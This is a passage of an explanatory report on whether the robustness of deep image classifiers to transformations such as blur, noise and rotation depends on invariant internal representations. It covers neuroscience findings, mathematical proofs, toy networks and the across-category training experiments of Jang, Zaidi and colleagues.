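# Does robustness to image transformations require invariant representations inside a deep network?

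## What are robustness and invariance, and why were they thought to go together?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and outputs a category, such as "dog" or "car". A classifier is robust if it still gives the right category after a change that doesn't affect what the picture shows, such as blurring a photograph of a dog. It is invariant if its internal activity for the altered picture matches its activity for the original. For decades, researchers in neuroscience and computer vision expected invariance to be the reason for robustness.

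### Inside a convolutional classifier

A computer stores a sharp photograph of a dog as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional neural network, the main kind of classifier in this subject, passes the grid through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. Each layer is made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and outputs a single number, which is its activity for that image. In many networks, a further step replaces negative sums with zero, so a neuron's activity is either zero or positive.

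In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes its input from one small patch, and neurons at different patches share the same weights. The layer works like one small pattern detector that slides over the whole image. *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree* (Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues, 2016) describes the network as a hierarchy of such detectors, in which neurons in higher layers respond to more complex things, up to object parts and whole objects. An early neuron might respond to the edge of the dog's ear, and a late one to its nose. These networks have about eight layers or more and millions of adjustable numbers, most of them weights. During training, a learning procedure compares the network's answers with the correct labels on many photographs and changes these numbers a little each time to reduce the error.

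The penultimate layer is the last layer of neurons before the one that scores the categories, and its activity for the dog photograph is a long list of numbers. The final step, called the readout, computes a score for each category by taking a weighted sum of those numbers. The category with the highest score is the network's answer. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, write the network as f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)), where x is the image, f₁ is everything up to and including the penultimate layer, and f₂ is the readout.

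### The two properties, and a warning about the words

A transformation is a change to an image that leaves the category of the depicted object the same. Examples are blurring, adding noise, rotating the image and shifting it to one side. If x is a sharp photograph of a dog and T is blurring, T(x) is the blurred photograph.

A network is robust to blur if its classification accuracy does not fall when the images are blurred. Accuracy depends only on the network's outputs and has to be measured over many images. A network is invariant to blur at a given layer if the neurons there respond to the blurred image T(x) as they do to the original image x. At the penultimate layer, this means f₁(T(x)) = f₁(x), where f₁ is the activity of that layer. The layer matters because blur softens every edge, and so may change the first layer's activity a great deal while barely changing a late layer's. *Robustness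 to Transformations Across Categories* (Jang, Zaidi and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction, using "robustness" for accuracy and "invariance" for the network's internal representation, meaning its internal activity.

Much of the literature does not distinguish robustness from invariance. Kvinge and colleagues point out that people in machine learning often call a model invariant when its output stays the same, and that what they mean depends heavily on the context. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) gives a typical definition, in which a function is invariant to a transformation if the transformation does not change its output. This is mathematically sound and applies to a single layer as well as to the whole network. But a classifier that answers "dog" both before and after a transformation then counts as invariant whatever its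 neurons do, and a reader can easily assume that the neurons are invariant too. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word both ways within a few pages, first for the similarity of a vision model's internal activity under rotation and then for the yes-or-no answers of vision-language models. This report uses the narrower sense from *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023), which measures invariance in the internal representation, and calls stable, correct answers only robustness.

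Equivariance is a related property, in which internal activity changes predictably when the image is transformed instead of staying the same. If the dog shifts to the right, the pattern of activity in a convolutional layer shifts to the right with it.

### What neuroscientists found in the brain

The expectation that recognition depends on invariance is older than deep networks. In 1947 Walter Pitts and Warren McCulloch, two founders of the mathematical study of neural networks, asked how a network of neurons could recognize a shape at any position and size, or a chord in any key. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) describes their two proposals. The network could combine its responses over many transformed versions of the input, or it could use feedback to bring the input into a standard form first.

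Almost every encounter with a dog casts a new pattern on the retina, because distance, angle, lighting and background all vary, so the visual system can't recognise the dog by looking up a single stored pattern. It must treat all of these patterns as equivalent without confusing any of them with a different object. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) calls this "invariance problem" the computational crux of recognition. A natural guess is that somewhere along the visual pathway there are neurons whose responses no longer depend on these variations.

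The most famous candidates come from Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted in their brains for clinical reasons. Of 993 units (single neurons or small clusters), 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those met the team's test for an invariant response to a particular person, building, animal or object. One unit responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, but hardly or not at all to pictures of other people, animals or landmarks. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and the letters of her name.

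These units lay in the medial temporal lobe, which serves memory and receives input from the visual areas. For visual cortex, the usual evidence comes from the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, the last in the chain of areas that handle object recognition. In *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, Ratan Murty and Arun (2017) recorded 127 neurons there while two monkeys viewed ten objects. The objects changed in size, position, rotation in the image plane or angle of view, and the changes were matched so that each kind altered the pixels by the same total amount. Under the larger changes, about 42 per cent of the neurons kept a statistically significant pattern of preferences among the objects across size and position, against 28 per cent across rotation and view. Tolerance of size and position also appeared earlier in the neurons' response than tolerance of rotation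 and view. VGG-16, a deep network not trained on these pictures, showed a similar ordering in one of its later layers.

Neither study shows invariance in the strict sense, though, where a neuron's activity stays the same when the image changes. Quian Quiroga and colleagues used the word for a unit that fires mainly at different pictures of the same individual, and such a unit could still fire more at some of those pictures than at others. Ratan Murty and Arun correlated each neuron's responses to the original objects with its responses to the altered ones. Suppose a neuron fires 10 spikes for a dog, 6 for a car and 2 for a shoe, and then 5, 3 and 1 when the same objects shrink. The correlation is perfect even though the activity has halved. DiCarlo and colleagues call this preserved order of preference "tolerance", and they argue that recognition needs nothing more from a single neuron. So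 the biological evidence for strict invariance was always weaker than the word "invariant" suggests.

### The theory of invariant signatures

A mathematical argument by Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues (2013), in *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity*, made the idea even more attractive. They noted that a child can learn to recognise a new object from a handful of examples, while a trained classifier needs thousands, and conjectured that transformations account for most of the difference. As an illustration, they rendered cars and aeroplanes from 3D models, all with the same position, size, viewpoint and lighting. A very simple classifier, which copied the label of the training image with the most similar raw pixels, then performed well after a single example of each category.

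Nobody lines up a brain's images in advance, so the theory needs a way to compute a description of an object, which the group calls a signature, that stays the same however the object has moved or turned. The method uses stored pictures called templates, which need not be related to the object. For example, the object might be a dog and the template a cup, stored in four orientations a quarter-turn apart. To compare the upright dog with each stored cup, the method multiplies matching pixels and adds up the products. Suppose the four results are 5, 2, 7 and 1. Comparing a turned dog with an upright cup gives the same number as comparing an upright dog with a cup turned the other way (⟨gI, t⟩ = ⟨I, g⁻¹t⟩ for an image I, a template t and a rotation g). So if the dog turns by a quarter, the same four results appear in a new order, 1, 5, 2 and 7. Their average is still 3.75 and their maximum is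 still 7. One average gives little information about the dog, but with enough templates the set of such summaries identifies the object and stays the same when the object turns.

The system in this example has never been shown a turned dog, but its experience with turned cups is enough for it to handle one. The prediction is that invariance acquired on some objects carries over to new ones, which Jang and colleagues later tested in deep networks. The method is almost the same as the first of the two 1947 proposals, combining responses over transformed versions. Anselmi and colleagues also suggested that the main computational goal of the brain's object-recognition pathway is to build signatures of this kind.

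The exact proof relies on transformations that can be reversed and chained together, as rotations can. Blur destroys detail, and random noise has no fixed reverse, so the proof covers neither. The theory does extend to some other transformations that don't meet these conditions, such as a face turning in depth, but there the invariance is approximate and depends on templates that resemble the new object.

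### From brains to trained networks

Researchers carried this way of thinking over to convolutional networks along with the design. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel proposed that certain cells in visual cortex pool the outputs of simpler cells that prefer the same edge at different positions, and early computer models copied this arrangement. Kheradpisheh and colleagues trace today's networks to those models. They add that shared weights handle changes in position, but a network has to learn any other invariance through training. On this view, called the invariance hypothesis, a network that can recognize blurred dogs after training on blurred images has presumably learned neurons whose responses don't change with blur.

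Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) made the effect of such training on behaviour much clearer in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They asked people and networks to sort images into 16 everyday categories under twelve kinds of distortion. Three standard networks without special training did about as well as people on minor colour changes and worse on everything else. The team then trained networks from scratch on one distortion each, and every network beat the human observers by a wide margin on the distortion it was trained on.

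The gain hardly carried over to other distortions, and training on one sometimes made performance on another worse. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on the first performed close to chance on the second. Training on more kinds of image did not solve the problem. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on eight kinds and left out one of the two noises, it reached high accuracy on all eight, but only 11 to 14 per cent on the missing noise. Guessing would give about 6 per cent, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70 per cent.

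*Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) reports a training method that improves robustness without using any distorted images. In *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026) note that starting from a model pretrained on a very large image collection helps substantially, but that further training on distorted images still falls short when the distortion is severe. They instead apply the older idea of getting robustness through invariance directly, by training one copy of a network on distorted images to reproduce the internal activity that another copy produces for the clean originals.

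Ordinary training rewards the correct label and doesn't require matching activity inside the network, and the 2018 results concern only labels. A network that names blurred dogs correctly may have neurons that respond to a dog's nose whether it is sharp or smeared. Or, as Jang and colleagues suggest, some parts of the network may specialise in transformed images and others in untransformed ones. One group of neurons would then respond to sharp noses and another to smeared ones, and both would add to the score for "dog". The network would give the same answers in either case, but the activity in its penultimate layer would be quite different.

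## Why does invariance guarantee robustness, but not the reverse?

If a transformation leaves the activity in even one layer of a network exactly the same, the network must give the same answer. The proof takes two lines. The reverse doesn't hold, because a network could be robust without invariance by using separate neurons for sharp and blurred noses. A toy network with four neurons is enough to show this.

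### The guarantee

A network can be split in two at any layer, not only the penultimate one. Write f(x) = g(h(x)), where h(x) is the list of activities at the chosen layer and g is everything after it. Suppose the layer is invariant to a transformation T, so that h(T(x)) = h(x). Then:

f(T(x)) = g(h(T(x)))

= g(h(x)) = f(x)

The proof doesn't depend on the object's category. If the network names a sharp photograph of a dog correctly, it also names the blurred one correctly, even if every dog in its training set was sharp. Jang and colleagues built their experiments on this consequence. The proof also makes no assumption about g, so invariance at a single layer is enough, and it makes every later layer invariant too. But invariance keeps the answer the same whether or not it is correct, so a network that mistakes the sharp dog for a wolf will also mistake the blurred one for a wolf.

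Exact invariance is hard to achieve, even for a change as simple as shifting an image sideways. Convolutional networks often lack it, though researchers long assumed they were invariant to shifts. They usually discard some values from their grid of activations at several points, and a small shift of the image affects which values remain. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) tested an ordinary network on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. When trained without shifted images, the network gave random shifts of the same image the same label only 88.1 per cent of the time.

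Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, changed the thinning step and raised this agreement to 100 per cent. Their networks reached it even before training, when the labels they produced were still useless. The guarantee also covers only the transformation for which the equality holds. According to *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023), Chaman and Dokmanić's method is nearly perfect for shifts by whole pixels, but only slightly better than an ordinary network for shifts by a fraction of a pixel. A further redesign achieved full agreement for both, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.08 per cent.

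### Why the proof doesn't run backwards

Reversing the argument would require cancelling g from both sides of g(h(T(x))) = g(h(x)). This is valid only if g never maps two different lists of activities to the same output, but a classifier's g routinely does. The penultimate layer of ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, has 512 neurons, and the network outputs a single category, so a vast number of activity lists produce the output "dog".

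With a linear readout, we can work out exactly which changes in activity leave the answer alone. The score for category k is w_k · h + b_k, where w_k is that category's set of readout weights and b_k is a constant. Suppose the network answers "dog" for the original image, and let δ = h(T(x)) − h(x) be the change in activity when the image is transformed. For each rival category j, let the margin m_j be the dog score minus the score for j. The answer stays "dog" if

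m_j + (w_dog − w_j) · δ > 0 for every rival j.

Suppose the original scores are 10 for dog and 7 for wolf, a margin of 3. If blurring lowers the dog score by 2 and raises the wolf score by 0.5, the margin shrinks to 0.5 and the network still answers "dog". If blurring lowers the dog score by 2 but raises the wolf score by 1.5, the margin becomes −0.5 and the answer changes to "wolf". Invariance is the special case in which δ is zero, but the condition also holds for any nonzero δ that keeps the margin positive.

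How far the activity can change without changing the label depends on the direction of the change, meaning the pattern of increases and decreases across neurons. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) gives the straight-line distance from an image's activity to the boundary where "dog" ties with category j as m_j / ‖w_dog − w_j‖, the margin divided by the length of the difference between the two sets of weights. Any change shorter than the smallest of these distances keeps the label "dog". A longer change may keep it too, because a change at right angles to all the differences w_dog − w_j leaves every margin unchanged.

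Activity in the layer feeding the readout can usually change in many ways without altering the gap between any two category scores. In a network with eight categories, the differences between the categories' readout weights span at most seven independent directions. If the layer has 512 neurons, its activity can therefore move in at least 505 independent directions without altering those gaps.

### A robust network with no invariant neurons

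Take two categories, A and B, and four neurons. Neuron a1 responds to an upright A and a2 to a rotated A, while b1 and b2 do the same for B. The score for A is a1 + a2, and the score for B is b1 + b2.

| Image | a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rotated A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Upright B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
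| Rotated B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Rotation leaves both scores unchanged, so the network is fully robust. But no active neuron is invariant. When A turns, a1 goes from 1 to 0 and a2 from 0 to 1. Neurons b1 and b2 stay at 0, but only because the image contains nothing they respond to. Jang and colleagues therefore calculate a neuron's invariance coefficient only from images that activate it. By that measure, all four neurons score 0, the lowest possible value.

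If we add a category C that appears only upright during training, the network learns a neuron c1 for upright C, and the score for C is c1. Nothing in training leads the network to develop a neuron for rotated C. When C is rotated, c1 falls to zero, and so does the score for C. If a2 responds even weakly to the rotated C, the network classifies it as A.

An invariant network that recognised upright C would also recognise rotated C. Failure on rotated C is therefore good evidence that a network that recognises upright C is not invariant, at least for images of C. Success on rotated C is weaker evidence that the network is invariant.

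### Across-category robustness without invariance

A second toy network shows why that conclusion is wrong. Let t be the strength of a transformation, with t = 0 for an untouched image, and let s be 1 if the image shows a particular category and 0 if it doesn't. Each category has two neurons of its own, with activities s(1 + t) and s(1 − t). The readout gives them equal weight, so the score is

s(1 + t) + s(1 − t) = 2s.

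When the category is present, raising t from 0 to 0.9 changes the pair of activities from (1, 1) to (1.9, 0.1), but the score is 2 in both cases. The neurons of the other categories stay at zero throughout.

Suppose category C appears in training only at t = 0. Both of its neurons output 1 for every training image of C. Standard training adjusts each readout weight in proportion to its neuron's activity, so two weights that start equal stay equal. An image of C at t = 0.9 therefore scores 2, the same as an untransformed image. The network is robust for C even though it was never trained on transformed images of C and neither of C's neurons is invariant.

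The example assumes that C's neurons have the form s(1 + t) and s(1 − t) even though no transformed C was in the training set. That could happen if the earlier layers had learned from other categories to register a property such as the amount of blur in the same way for every object. Experiments would have to test whether real networks do this. Even if they don't, the example shows that robustness is logically possible without invariance. Jang and colleagues agree, writing that across-category robustness follows from invariance "but not the reverse", and that confirming invariance requires an analysis of the neural activity.

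### What has to stay the same

A single invariant neuron does not guarantee robustness, because changes in other neurons may still alter the scores. If every neuron in a layer is exactly invariant, the layer's activity as a whole is too, and the two-line proof applies. But the scores also stay the same if the activity changes only in directions the readout does not use. The differences between scores are unchanged whenever (w_i − w_j) · δ is zero for every pair of categories, even if δ, the change in activity, is large.

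Both toy networks meet this weaker condition. In the second, δ is (0.9, −0.9) for the two neurons of the category shown, and equal weights turn that into 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The sum of the two neurons is invariant, although neither neuron is. A neuron in a further layer that computed this sum would be invariant.

Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, draw a similar distinction in real data. They call a population of neurons invariant to an object's pose if pose hardly affects the neurons' activity, and factorised if pose does affect it, but in directions separate from those that carry the object's identity. In recordings from macaques, both properties increased from V4, an earlier visual area, to the inferotemporal cortex.

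To find out how much factorisation matters, Lindsey and Issa mathematically rotated the differences between objects in the recorded data so that they overlapped more with the variation among images of the same object. The amount of invariance stayed the same, but a decoder trained to name the object from the activity became much less accurate in both areas. Invariance alone therefore couldn't explain how well the original activity supported recognition.

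The same team compared a wide range of trained networks with an untrained one. In the final layers, training increased factorisation for background, lighting, pose and camera viewpoint. It also usually increased invariance to background and lighting, but it reduced invariance to pose and viewpoint. So a network can get better at recognising objects while its activity becomes more sensitive to how they are turned.

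For damaged images, the separation is less complete. Kirti and Zylberberg (2026), in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, trained ResNet-18 networks to sort microscope images of blood cells into eight types. They applied 11 kinds of damage to the test images, including blur, at five strengths each, and measured how the activity in the penultimate layer changed. After ordinary training, 61 per cent of the change (measured as variance) lay in the few directions that distinguish the cell types. Adding a penalty during training cut this share to 16.3 per cent by moving the change into other directions rather than suppressing it.

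The penalty raised average accuracy on damaged images only modestly, from 57.9 to 61.0 per cent, while both kinds of network were above 97 per cent accurate on clean images. Kirti and Zylberberg then used a separate set of images to identify the ten directions in which damage changed the activity most, and removed those directions before the readout. This raised the accuracy of the networks trained with the penalty to 69.3 per cent but made the ordinary networks worse, presumably because the same directions also carried information about the cell type. None of these networks was robust, but the results show that the direction of a change in activity matters as well as its size.

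*i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) is a network in which exact invariance is impossible in almost every layer. Every step before the final averaging and readout has an exact inverse, so the image can be reconstructed from the activity in any earlier layer. Two images that differ in even one pixel therefore produce different activity there. One version still had the same error rate as ResNet-50, an ordinary network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Both misclassified 24.7 per cent of images, although i-RevNet used about seven times as many adjustable numbers.

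ImageNet images show objects in many poses and lighting conditions, so i-RevNet must handle a lot of variation. But it doesn't have to keep images of the same category far apart. Jacobsen and colleagues found that the activations for such images moved closer together from layer to layer, while the categories separated. The final averaging can discard information, so the representation after it could still be exactly invariant.

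### Why near-invariance is not enough

If h(T(x)) is close but not equal to h(x), the rest of the network can still give a different answer. Suppose blurring lowers the margin between the dog and wolf scores by 0.1. This changes the label of a photograph with a margin of 0.05, but not of one with a margin of 3.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose each of 512 neurons in the penultimate layer changes by only 0.01, and each affects the margin with a weight of 1 or −1. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel out and typically move the margin by about 0.23, but if every change lowers the margin, it falls by 5.12.

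People can produce this kind of alignment on purpose by making adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly, usually with a search procedure, so that a classifier gets them wrong. Ngnawé and colleagues note that even the most robust networks, trained to resist such attacks, can be sensitive to alterations that people can't see. In their main tests, an alteration could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range. For all but two of the networks they examined, the gap between the two highest scores was a good guide to how large an alteration an image could withstand, with a correlation of up to 0.86.

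An adversarial attack may barely change a network's activity in one layer but change it greatly in another. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tracks these changes layer by layer and finds that they can grow sharply at a few of the steps between layers. Near-invariance in an early layer is therefore only weak evidence of robustness, because later layers can magnify the remaining difference. Jang and colleagues cite adversarial examples for the same reason when they argue that only perfect invariance ensures robustness.

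Near-invariance still helps in practice. Ordinary blur and noise aren't chosen to push the network's activity in the worst possible direction, and robustness is measured by average accuracy, so a few misclassified images hardly affect it. High but imperfect invariance may well be why a network is robust. But Jang and colleagues point out that it may also be a by-product that contributes nothing, so a high measured value isn't enough to show that invariance causes the robustness.

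### Results on function and representation

The same asymmetry appears when researchers compare different networks. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of methods for such comparisons, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) conclude that if two networks give different outputs, their activity must differ at some layer, unless the difference arises entirely in the final classification layer. Similar outputs, however, can come from dissimilar activity. The researchers add that outputs may match closely only because the test images were easy. The same reasoning applies to one network and a transformation if we treat h(x) and h(T(x)) as two descriptions of the same image.

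*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves how loose the connection can be in a two-layer linear network. The network's hidden activity is W₁x and its output is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. The paper derives a formula for all pairs of W₁ and W₂ that minimize the error on any given set of training data.

Part of the freedom in that formula comes from mixing the hidden neurons reversibly and undoing the mixing in the next layer. This changes the hidden activity but not the output. It can't break exact invariance, because two images with equal activity before the mixing have equal activity after it. Invariance can break when the hidden layer also responds to input features that vary between images but are irrelevant to the task. The layer may do this as long as W₂ cancels the features' effect on the output. A transformation that alters only such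 features then changes the hidden activity and leaves the output exactly the same.

Braun and colleagues prove that neither good performance on new data nor robustness to random input noise removes this freedom. They also demonstrate a similar freedom in a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits. They adjusted its weights until the activity for 1,024 training images, when plotted, formed a picture of two elephants, yet the predicted labels for the entire training set stayed the same.

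Robustness to noise in the network's own weights is an exception, since in linear networks its strictest form does imply invariance. Random errors in W₂ do more damage when the hidden activity is large, and errors in W₁ do more damage when the weights in W₂ are large. The linear networks that withstand both best are those with the smallest total of squared hidden activity and squared W₂ weights. Braun and colleagues prove that in these networks the training data fix the pattern of hidden activity, apart from a rotation or reflection of the whole pattern. It follows from their formulas that two training images with identical outputs must also have identical hidden activity.

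The toy networks show that the pressure comes from the size of the activities and weights. In the four-neuron network, the squared activities for upright and rotated A add up to 2, and so do the squared readout weights for A, for a total of 4. A single neuron that responded to both versions would reduce the total to 3. In the second network, the squared activity rises from 2 at t = 0 to 3.62 at t = 0.9 without improving the score. The proof covers only linear networks, but the digit classifiers behaved similarly. Versions with superfluous, duplicated or rescaled neurons gave the same outputs as the originals but lost accuracy faster when Braun and colleagues added noise to the weights.

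Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove a result that isn't restricted to linear networks. Two sets of layer activity are representationally similar if a predictor of a given type, such as a linear one, can reconstruct each from the other. They are functionally similar for a task if each supports the task as well as the other does once a predictor has translated between them. Under some conditions on the type of predictor, representational similarity implies functional similarity for every task whose answer depends only on the input. The converse fails because two sets can hold the same information about the task and differ in everything else.

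Almudévar and Ortega checked this on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained networks. As representational similarity approached its maximum, the probability of high functional similarity approached 1, but high functional similarity was also common when representational similarity was low. The study covered only image classifiers, left out transformers, and compared only networks of the same general type.

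Their theorem allows for a step that recodes the activity, so it doesn't replace the two-line proof. If rotating an image made every A activate the neuron for B and every B activate the neuron for A, the activity for rotated images would be a perfect recoding of the original activity and would count as similar. But an unchanged readout would get every rotated image wrong. With a fixed readout, the general guarantee requires strict equality, h(T(x)) = h(x).

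### When equal scores do imply equal activity

Robustness does guarantee invariance at the penultimate layer if there are enough categories and all their scores stay the same. Unchanged scores mean that the change in activity, δ, is at right angles to every difference between two sets of readout weights. If those differences cover every direction in the layer, δ must be zero. Covering every direction requires more categories than neurons. A ResNet-18 has 512 penultimate neurons, so it can meet this condition when trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, but not when trained on eight types of blood cell.

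Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) use the same condition to compare two networks in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. If both networks assign identical probabilities to every category for every input, their penultimate-layer activities differ by at most an invertible linear transformation. Robustness requires far less, because only the top category has to stay the same when the image is transformed.

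Nearly identical output probabilities don't guarantee similar representations either. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two networks' probabilities can be arbitrarily close, as measured by KL divergence, even when no linear transformation aligns their internal activities. The differences can lie in categories to which both networks assign very low probability. If a category's probability drops from one in a million to one in a billion, the KL divergence barely changes, but the category's score falls by almost 7 relative to the likely ones.

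Nielsen and colleagues prove that similar scores limit how far the activities can differ, though the limit is weak if changing the activities in some directions has little effect on the scores. For a network with enough categories, comparing all the scores for x and T(x) would therefore give much better evidence about invariance than comparing only the labels.

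## How does the across-category test work, and what did it find?

In the across-category test, researchers train a network on transformed images of some categories and then test it on transformed images of the rest. Zaidi, Boix and colleagues introduced the test in a 2020 preprint, *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, and Jang and colleagues published an extended version of the study in *Neural Computation* in 2023. The team found that training a network on transformed images of more categories made it better at recognising transformed images of the others. The improvement was large for blur and filtering but very small for rotation.

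### Why the test uses categories never seen transformed

Within-category robustness is robustness on new images of categories that appeared transformed in training. It is weak evidence that a network's neurons are invariant, because a network trained on both sharp and blurred dogs can recognize new images of both using separate neurons for each.

If the same network saw cats only in sharp photographs during training but still names blurred cats correctly, it must be using something it learned from sharp cats or from other categories. It could be relying on invariant neurons or on pairs of neurons whose changes cancel out in the readout. But success on blurred cats rules out the simplest alternative to invariance, in which the network learns how each category looks when blurred from blurred examples of that category.

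Zaidi and colleagues point out that when robustness carries over across categories, a network also needs fewer training images, because only some of the categories have to appear transformed.

### The training procedure

Each network in the main experiment trained on only one transformation, because Geirhos and colleagues had found that training on one kind of distortion rarely helps with another. The face experiments had 388 categories, each a person. Suppose the transformation is blur and 50 of these people are seen-transformed categories. The training procedure picks people and photographs at random. If a photograph shows one of the 50, it is equally likely to appear blurred or sharp. Photographs of the other 338 people are always sharp.

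After training, the team measured accuracy on blurred test photographs separately for the 50 people (within-category accuracy) and the other 338 (across-category accuracy).

The team then trained more networks with larger numbers of seen-transformed categories. Each larger set added randomly picked categories to the smaller set. If the team had drawn a completely new set each time, a change in accuracy might have come from swapping easy faces for hard ones.

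Every network had to choose among all 388 people, whichever group a test photograph came from. If the network had to choose only among the people in the group being tested, the across-category test would become easier as that group shrank, because there would be fewer wrong answers. Guessing at random among 388 people gives an accuracy of about 0.3 per cent.

These networks differ in how many transformed images they train on, although Zaidi and colleagues say they differ only in the number of seen-transformed categories. If every person is equally likely to come up, about 1.3 per cent of the training images are blurred when there are 10 seen-transformed people, and 25 per cent when there are 194. The design therefore can't separate the benefit of seeing more categories transformed from the benefit of seeing more transformed images.

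### Why not train in two stages?

Jang and colleagues rejected the more obvious procedure of training the network on the seen-transformed categories first and adding the others afterwards, because a network trained this way could fail the test for reasons unrelated to invariance.

If the second stage adjusts the whole network, training on sharp images alone may erase what the network learned about blur, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The alternative is to freeze the network after the first stage and train only a new classifier on top of it. But features learned from one set of people may be poor at telling other people apart, even in sharp photographs. Either problem would lower the across-category accuracy, so nobody could tell whether a lack of invariance had caused a low result.

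Training on both groups at once avoids these two problems but introduces another. Every blurred training image shows a seen-transformed category, so the network can use the blur itself to narrow down the answer.

The team mentions meta-learning, in which a network practises learning new categories from a few examples, as another possible setting for the test. It is not yet known whether the results would be the same.

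### Datasets, networks and transformations

FaceScrub, the face collection, has more than 50,000 photographs, roughly 130 per person. The team used a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on it, with five convolutional layers and two further layers. They removed two steps that normally shrink the grid of activity early in the network, because recognising faces depends on fine detail. In the extended version of the study, they repeated the face experiments with Inception, a network of a different design, and found a consistent pattern.

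The team also trained ResNet-18 networks on a second dataset, ImageNet, which has about 1.4 million photographs in 1,000 categories. These categories include very different objects, whereas a network trained on FaceScrub has to distinguish between faces that look much alike.

The team chose 12 transformations in four families, drawing on earlier findings that networks can become robust to such changes through training.

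| Family | Transformations | What they do to an image |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Greyscale; colour rotation | Remove the colour; turn every hue by 180 degrees around the colour wheel |
| Convolutional | Blur; high-pass, horizontal and vertical filtering; contrast inversion | Smooth the image; emphasise fine detail or edges; swap light and dark |
| Noise | White noise; salt-and-pepper noise | Add a random amount to each pixel value; set half of the pixels to the lowest or highest value |
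| Geometric | Thinning; rotation by 90 degrees; rotation by 180 degrees | Halve the width of the image and pad the sides; turn the whole image |

To set the strength of the blur and white noise, the team took a network trained only on untransformed FaceScrub images and increased each transformation step by step until the network's accuracy on the transformed faces fell below 10 per cent. For ImageNet, the threshold was 15 per cent. A network that learns nothing useful from the transformed training images should therefore do badly on these two transformations, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

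The other transformations had fixed settings on FaceScrub. A quarter-turn and the chosen blur may not be equally hard for a network that wasn't trained to handle them, so differences between the families may partly reflect how severe each transformation was.

On ImageNet, the team tested only blur, high-pass filtering and the two kinds of noise, because ImageNet photographs already show objects in many orientations, sizes, colours and contrasts. For example, if a category's ordinary training photographs include tilted objects, it can't count as a category the network has never seen rotated.

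### Accuracy rises with the number of transformed categories

The team first trained networks with every category transformed, to check that they behaved as in earlier research. The networks were robust to the transformation they had trained on but generally not to the others, with two exceptions. Every network was fairly robust to colour changes, perhaps because ordinary photographs already vary in lighting. Networks trained on blur were also slightly robust to noise. According to the team, blur leads the first layer to combine information over larger patches of the image, which helps average out the noise.

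In the main experiment, across-category accuracy rose with the number of seen-transformed categories for every transformation, but at very different rates. For colour changes, accuracy was high with only a few seen-transformed categories. But this is weak evidence that the networks transferred anything, because networks trained without any colour changes already handled them quite well.

Blur and the other convolutional transformations are more informative, because a network without special training does badly on the chosen blur. Across-category accuracy rose substantially for these transformations, though not as high as for colour. For noise, it was about the same as for the convolutional transformations on ImageNet and lower on FaceScrub. Within-category accuracy for noise on FaceScrub was also 10 to 20 per cent lower than for other transformations. The noise seems to have made the faces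 hard to recognise even for networks trained on noisy pictures of the same people, so the low across-category accuracy need not mean that robustness to noise transfers poorly.

Geometric transformations had the lowest across-category accuracy. Networks did better on thinning than on rotation, where accuracy rose by only a few per cent even with the largest numbers of seen-transformed categories. Zaidi and colleagues suggest that geometric transformations are harder because they move the parts of the object around. Blurring a face changes how the eyes look but leaves them in place, whereas turning it upside down puts the mouth above the eyes. To handle such changes, a network has to take into account how distant parts of the image relate to each other, which earlier studies had found difficult for networks that process an image in a single pass from input to output.

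The shape of the increase also depended on the dataset. For convolutional and noise transformations on FaceScrub, accuracy rose linearly, so 50 more seen-transformed people gave the same gain whether the network had already seen 50 or 250. On ImageNet, accuracy rose logarithmically, so going from 100 to 200 seen-transformed categories would help as much as going from 200 to 400.

The team's explanation is that faces resemble each other. What a network learns from one blurred nose probably applies to the next person's nose, but may be of little use for a blurred teapot. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different networks, different numbers of categories and very different numbers of images per category. An experiment that varied only the similarity of the categories would test the explanation better.

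### Does rotation always transfer poorly?

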